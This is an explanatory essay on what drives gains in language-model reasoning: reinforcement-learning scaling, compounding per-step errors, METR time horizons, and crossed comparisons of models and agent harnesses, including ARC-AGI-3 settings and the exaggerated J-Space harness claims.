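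Laboratories report steady gains too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes scores that rise linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, both for single attempts and for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose on problems the model had not trained on. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote that major gains were coming from expanding RL.

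A straight line on a logarithmic axis also means diminishing returns, and Ord built a pessimistic argument on this. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model show scores on the AIME rising with RL and with the length of the model's reasoning. Letting the model write 100 times more raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the slope for RL is about half as steep, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases, which gives Ord's figure of 10,000 times more RL. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.

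Early increases in RL added little to the total computation used in training because RL started so small. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used RL amounting to 3.75% of its pretraining computation, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ord calculates that when RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 times the pretraining computation to 1.1 times. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, which xAI's launch chart suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that RL computation would have to grow a millionfold for RL alone to match the improvement between two generations of GPT, and judges this infeasible.

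Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many of the gains come through longer answers, but disputes the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, so Ord had to read slopes off a few unlabelled points. Algorithms also improve, and in Khatri and colleagues' comparison the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o3. Epoch AI adds that comparing slopes leaves out the tasks that RL makes possible and that the earlier model could not do with any amount of computation during use. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December.

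### What "imitating reasoning" means

A language model imitates something different at each stage of training, and at one stage it barely imitates anything, although critics often call its reasoning an imitation.

Some pretraining text shows people working things out, and a model that predicts it well learns the steps. But much of it gives only results. A page that states 3,847 × 6,259 = 24,078,373 shows no working, and the author probably used a calculator. A model that has never seen that line can predict the product only by calculating it, which is harder than what the author did. Training on prediction also teaches a model to reproduce bad arguments as faithfully as good ones, because both appear in the data.

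Distillation is the closest to copying, although it sometimes seems to teach the model procedures it lacked. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

RL rewards correct answers rather than imitation of existing text. Ord points out that, unlike next-token prediction, it has a record of exceeding human ability. The usual example is AlphaZero, which dropped the human games that earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from and became stronger by playing itself. A language model can't start from nothing, so its RL begins after it has learned by imitation. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL on hard puzzles brought out correct moves that the fine-tuned model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened some wrong ones.

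"Imitation" can describe how a model learned or what it now does, and a model that learned by imitation may now be doing more than imitating. A child learns long division by copying a teacher, but once the child can divide numbers the teacher never used, people stop calling it imitation, even if the child still makes mistakes. A model that solves new problems, at lengths and in forms missing from its training data, meets the same standard. If its answers also depend on the right intermediate quantities, as Llama-3.1-8B's answers to small sums do, there is little reason to say it is only imitating. The useful questions are then how far the method extends and how often it fails.

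The scaling view's first premise, that training finds approximations to reasoning, is therefore less of a problem than it sounds. Sutton writes that general methods need only be able to find good approximations. An approximate step that fails once in 10,000 tries is good enough for most purposes, while one that fails once in 100 is not, because errors add up over many steps.

### How small errors add up

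Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half gives the length it finishes half the time,

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is close to 0.69 / (1 − p) when errors are rare. The same calculation with 0.99 in place of 0.5 gives the length it finishes 99% of the time.

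| Chance of getting one step right | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets a model handle tasks ten times as long. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step hardly seems to change on a short test, but its success rate on a 500-step task rises from under 1% to 61%. Advocates of scale therefore care about improvements that look negligible.

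However, a model can correct some of its mistakes. If a model with p = 0.99 notices and repairs nine of every ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the number of steps it can finish half the time rises from 69 to 693. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes the growing length of the tasks that models complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A scaffold can produce the same effect from outside the model by taking a vote on each step.

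### Tests of long procedures

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and an optimisation problem, where they could count the steps each answer required. Accuracy collapsed as the problems grew. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, including with written steps, it was almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen, and showed mathematically that small errors at each step would drive accuracy towards zero as problems grew.

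The results hold for those models but not for the strongest ones of 2026, which got every product of up to 20 digits right in Mohsenvand's comparison. The schoolbook method for a 20-digit product takes 400 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.999 would complete 400 steps without an error only 67% of the time, so these models either make far fewer mistakes or correct them. They used no scaffold, so this is one of the cleaner results in favor of training.

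Apple researchers revived the argument in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase, including the Towers of Hanoi. The models did well on medium-sized puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at the Towers of Hanoi with around ten disks. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help, which suggested that the models couldn't carry out a procedure even when they had it.

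Within days, Alex Lawsen objected to the study's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The largest Hanoi puzzles required more moves than a model could write in one answer, and some answers included a note that the model was stopping for that reason. One set of river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but Apple's grading counted the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the Hanoi moves, the models wrote a correct one for 15 disks.

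The objections are right about the largest puzzles but don't explain every failure. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, which was well within the limits of the time. Writing a program shows that a model knows the procedure, but Apple was testing whether it could carry one out. A simpler explanation is that a small, steady error rate produces a sudden collapse when one wrong move counts as total failure. With a per-move accuracy of p = 0.99, a model has a 0.003% chance of listing all 1,023 moves correctly, and at p = 0.999 it has a 36% chance. So the collapse is poor evidence that the model lacks the procedure. A weaker model, gpt-4.1-mini, later made over a million moves without a mistake when a program took votes on each one. The collapse is good evidence that reasoning models in early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures without such help.

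### How far the strongest models get

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on longer and messier work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or security. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates for successive models.

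| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were hard enough to measure its limit. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also may not represent the same amount of progress each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to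 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the more recent gains are more impressive.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time isn't reliability. After METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the results at 80% success were much lower. If mistakes were independent and equally likely throughout a task, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR has no 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at lower reliability.

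The formula has limits, though. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent's horizon on METR's first set of tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so if its failures had come from random slips at a constant rate, it should have succeeded in all six runs on at most 7% of the 90-minute to 3-hour tasks and failed in all six on at most 5%. Much of its unreliability therefore depended on the task. Voting or further attempts would do little for the tasks it always failed, because the model consistently lacked a skill, a piece of knowledge or an approach they required.

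Work inside AI companies also goes less well than the benchmark suggests. Using data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. These tasks are tens of times shorter than estimates extrapolated from benchmarks, partly because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. METR also found that agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

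In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern if RL supplied much of the reliability, since RL needs answers that a program can check.

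Language models now write research-level mathematical proofs that pass a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. They can evidently produce long chains of dependent steps without an error in the final version, though the checker may have rejected many attempts first.

### Which results used scaffolds

The time horizons measure models together with scaffolds. METR connects each model to a program that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, and adjusts that program on a separate set of tasks. Some of these programs are simple, and others are full coding agents such as Claude Code. Better tools could therefore account for some of the growth, and Marcus thinks that code interpreters, verification and harnesses explain much of the recent growth. METR's figures can't separate the effect of better tools from that of better models, because both the scaffold and the model vary.

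Muse Spark's 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, depended on several agents reasoning in parallel. Its gains during RL came from training, as did the curves that Khatri and colleagues measured. OpenAI's AIME results for o1 and o3 reflect both training and much longer answers. Single-pass performance is the most direct measure of what is in the weights, and Epoch AI notes that it too seems to be improving exponentially, apparently without much help from RL. The four-digit products that GPT-5.5 gets right without written steps are an example, and they suggest that pretraining is still making models better at reasoning.

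### Whether scale is enough

Pretraining can't grow forever on human text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that there were around 300 trillion tokens of public human text and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if their demand for data kept growing. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, training on a fixed number of tokens D leaves an error of B/D^b that no increase in model size can remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that pretraining grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 but has grown little since, apart from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon retired.

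Developers have partly replaced human text with synthetic solutions and with the attempts that models generate during RL. They have also learned to use data and chips more efficiently. Meta says its new pretraining method matches its previous model's ability with less than a tenth of the computation. The supply of good problems may also become a limit, since Khatri and colleagues extended RL training mostly by reusing the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems.

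Some prominent researchers think scaling will fall short. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI. LeCun wants systems that learn an abstract model of the world and plan with it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field is returning to an "age of research", this time with large computers. Transformer responds that little hard evidence suggests scaling will stop working soon. The time horizons support this for checkable work, but the critics' doubts about judgement and learning from little experience remain open.

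Sutskever's point fits the record more easily than LeCun's, because much recent progress came from better methods. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. So although larger training runs predictably improve reliability, how much they help depends on methods that researchers find by experiment.

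Those experiments are expensive too. Epoch AI examined three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of each company's spending on computation for research and development. Laboratories usually spend more on the smaller runs that show them how to do the largest one than on the largest run itself.

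## Scaffolds and stronger models compared directly

Building a scaffold usually costs far less than training a model, so one way to value a scaffold is by how much extra training would bring the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with computation C reaches some score with the help of a technique, and a model of the same kind would need computation C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

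The estimates come from published scores, not new experiments. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training computation, so Toolformer's gain in those terms was more than 20-fold. In the table, the one-off cost is the fine-tuning as a share of the original training, and the running cost is relative to using the model without the technique.

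| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Asking for written steps | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| LATS, a program that runs the model as an agent | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80× |
| A trained verifier that picks one of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
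| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, plus a majority vote | over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | 10% | over 64× |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, meaning each helped more than a fivefold increase in pretraining computation would. The gains are large partly because extra pretraining improves models so slowly. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, 20 times more computation lowers a model's loss by only about 14%, so a technique can match that with a small improvement. On following instructions, where pretraining hardly helps, the gain from fine-tuning was above 3,900. Extra training also helps with many tasks at once, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at a single model size and left open how it would change as models grew.

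Later researchers have mostly compared scaffolds with models on the same tasks instead of converting gains into computation.

### Why both have to vary

Running one model in two scaffolds shows what the scaffold does for that model. Running two models in one scaffold shows which does better there. Neither test shows whether a scaffold suits some models better than others. A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold, preferably several times, and *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the scores from such a design into

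score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score across all harnesses and the overall average. The harness effect is the difference between a harness's average score across all models and the overall average. The interaction is the part of a particular model-harness pair's score that the overall average and these two effects don't account for.

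Ramp, which sells financial software to businesses, ran coding agents both in the harnesses made by the agents' own developers and in a generic one that offers only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) picked out the models whose scores fell the most and the least in the generic harness. The index is a combined ability score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the other figures are percentages of tasks solved.

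| Model | Index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

GPT-6.1 Terra beats Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each runs in its own harness but loses by 10.6 points when both run in the generic one. Splitting those four scores with the formula gives a model effect of 2.0 points either side of the average, a harness effect of 1.6 and an interaction of 3.3. Testing the models in only one setting would therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion about which is better.

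This still isn't a fully crossed design, because "own harness" means a different program for each developer. The figures can't show whether OpenAI's harness is better than Anthropic's or just suits OpenAI's models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes a similar problem with scaffolds that appear on only one benchmark.

Across 13 models, micjm found that those with a higher index tended to lose less in the generic harness. The index explained 30% of the variation in losses, and a trend at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in 20 (p = 0.051). Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8, so something besides general ability matters. One plausible factor is how much each developer trained its model inside its own harness.

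### Crossed tests of coding agents

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The mini-swe-agent scaffold provides only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
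| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and the interaction 0.4%. Scaffolds mattered most for Inkling, the weakest of the three models, but with its best scaffold it still scored four points below GLM-5.3 with its worst. These shares depend on the models compared. The three are from the same generation and score close to the maximum, so neither models nor scaffolds had much room to differ.

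The scaffold had a bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points.

METR reached a similar result when it tested commercial products on longer tasks. It normally uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in about half (50.7%) of statistical resamplings. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more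 work for a user who wasn't there, so some of these products' design may not help on tasks with no human involved. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

These comparisons are all between working scaffolds. Even the simplest gives the model a command line, a loop and the results of its own actions, and a model without those can't do the tasks at all. So the comparisons show only that elaborate scaffolds add little to simple ones, at least for coding with strong models.

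### Which models gain most

On long-context problems, *LongHarness Bench* (2026) found that weaker models tend to gain more from harnesses. Choosing the best of several harnesses for each model raised scores from 0% to 38.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 9.5% to 42.5% for GLM-5.3 and from 60% to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That halved the gap between Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 60 points to 29.5. A harness could also lower a model's score. OpenCode cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one task from 44% to 0%, although mini-swe-agent raised its score on another from 44% to 100%.

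Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro read a small model's failures on a routine business task and rewrite the small model's harness, with a budget of $20 per search. They then tested the new harness on held-out cases. The figures are average scores on seven tasks, such as approving budgets and auditing attendance records.

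| Model | Generic harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| ministral-3-8b | 9.5 | 25.0 |
| qwen3-coder-30b | 26.9 | 74.8 |
| gemma-4-26b | 31.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7 | not tested |

Gemma reached 89% of Gemini's score at 4% of the cost. The weakest model gained only 15.5 points and still scored zero on two tasks. Yang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a harness can't make up for missing core abilities.

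The two results are consistent if scaffolds help models of middling ability most. A model must be able to use the scaffold but still make enough mistakes for the scaffold to fix. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) shows part of this pattern among very small models. As model size rose from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, the best harness's lead over one rival fell from 0.49 to about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another harness stayed near the bottom throughout because it rejected the models' replies for not matching its required format.

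The adapted harnesses also supplied a lot of knowledge. One gave Gemma a fixed plan for budget approval, removed unneeded tools and blocked it from sending the same message twice. Another told it how the company's database tables were named, which latent ability could not have supplied. The harnesses worked because each task followed the same routine every time. When the researchers made two of the tasks more varied, the score with adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. Gemini never got an adapted harness, so the comparison is between a small model with a tailored harness and a large model without one.

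### The J-Space case

In August 2026, exaggerated figures suggested that a good harness could make up for a small model. J-Space, an open-source harness, was claimed to bring the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash level with GLM-5.3 on agent tasks and put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5, while running 2.53 times faster. When a GitHub user followed the instructions and tested it on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the score fell, and the model used more tokens and ran more slowly. According to *Harness 神器 J-Space 造假案背后，思维链作者暴论，小模型 + 工具干不掉顶级大模型*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, the developer admitted that the figures were exaggerated, never produced reproducible logs, and began deleting the complaints.

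Around the same time, Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 chain-of-thought paper, argued that a small model with tools can't match a large one, because tool calls take time and small errors at each step accumulate on long tasks. A small model asked what people think of a music festival may also read only three comments, while a large one has already learned from thousands. According to Leiphone, Omar Khattab, who co-wrote the work on recursive language models, agreed with Wei because passing compressed results from call to call loses information that a model attending to the whole text would keep.

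Wei's point about speed is hard to dispute. His point about errors holds only where nothing outside the model catches them, since voting on each step let a cheap model complete a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi. One fraudulent harness is weak evidence against others, but it is a good reason to distrust any harness gain that only its developer has measured.

### Old models in newer scaffolds

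If pretrained models hold much unused ability, an old model in a good modern scaffold should perform nearly as well as newer models. None of these studies ran a model several years old in the best scaffold of late 2026, but two comparisons come close to that test.

Many people built scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 33.6% in the original SWE-agent scaffold to 53.6% in one called PatchPilot. Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2% in an improved SWE-agent. Better scaffolding therefore closed about half of the 39.6-point gap between Sonnet in the original SWE-agent and Opus 4. But Sonnet scored 49.0% in the same improved SWE-agent that Opus 4 used, and PatchPilot closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two scores.

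Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the model fixed while the scaffold changed. They ran one open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness designed for that family of models, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend across releases (ρ = 0.208, p = 0.231). It peaked at 39% in one of the earliest releases, while token use rose by over 70%. Releases that mostly added features tended to solve more tasks. The study could have missed a real improvement of a few points because it used only 50 tasks, and the releases span only months. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that ordinary harness development steadily exposes more of a fixed model's abilities.

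### Two settings on a puzzle benchmark

The most striking gains from a scaffold come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares how many moves a model takes with how many people take. The official harness was deliberately plain so that models could be compared on equal terms, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

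The effect persisted in a much stronger model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the plain harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with its developer's own method of managing context. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The developer's method also cost less.

The settings are the same for every game and contain no information about any of them, so by the criterion for latent ability they expose something the model already had. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and already used both settings in its products, so the ability went unused only in the test, where the plain harness lacked something the models were trained to rely on.

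François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a sensible distinction in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer. At the test's launch, a harness that researchers had written with a few public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize now publishes separate scores for the plain set-up and the developer's set-up.

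Better models also made large gains in the plain harness. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% there, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 in a general-purpose harness, a result that would favour scaffolds far more. But this is the vendor's own figure, and it would need confirmation on the private games, since anyone can study the public ones.

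### The dispute over unused ability

When GPT-5 was new, people on an AI forum argued over whether the models of the day had large reserves of unused ability. The writer who began the argument pointed out that nobody knew most of GPT-3's abilities when it came out. The writer said companies were racing to build the next model instead of studying the last one, and predicted that in three years people would know far better how to use those models, even if no one could yet name the technique. If so, safety rules that take effect at a given level of ability would take effect too late.

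One critic thought the reserve of latent ability had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now draws out much of what is easy to reach. In this critic's view, spending vastly more computation on each task might make abilities available six to twelve months earlier, but at an impractical price. Another noted that Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% with more help, and that METR's work on scaffolds had gained less than waiting six months for a better model. A third, who had watched models fail in ways that looked like a lack of intelligence, proposed testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's performance with the best possible help.

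On software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not far from its limits. The critics allowed that models might be further from their limits on messier work, such as running a small shop, where developers had trained them less. ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence for the first writer, since a careful public test understated a leading model's score by a factor of three. But the testers had missed the ability and the developer had not, which is a narrower concern than a model having abilities that nobody knows how to reach.

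### What training absorbs

Scaffold gains on a given kind of task seem to shrink as models improve. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 20 points. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far richer one. Saturation doesn't fully explain this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the share of faulty tasks at 5–10%, which leaves more than ten points that a better scaffold could have gained. Models probably learned in training to do what scaffolds once made them do, since developers now directly reward planning a fix, running the tests and trying again.

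One exception is CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it in the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, while the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in the benchmark's scaffold than in Claude Code. Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 is another exception. Tools, extra passes through the model, and memory that outlasts the context window all come from outside the weights, so training can teach a model to use them but can't make them unnecessary.

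Scaffolds and training substitute for each other mainly on routine work, where a harness can supply the procedure and a small model can follow it cheaply. On other work, they do better together. In *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol without a harness beat every weaker model with one, and it scored higher still with its own best harness. The Ramp figures suggest that the two are becoming harder to separate, because a model that has learned to work inside one harness can lose ten points outside it.
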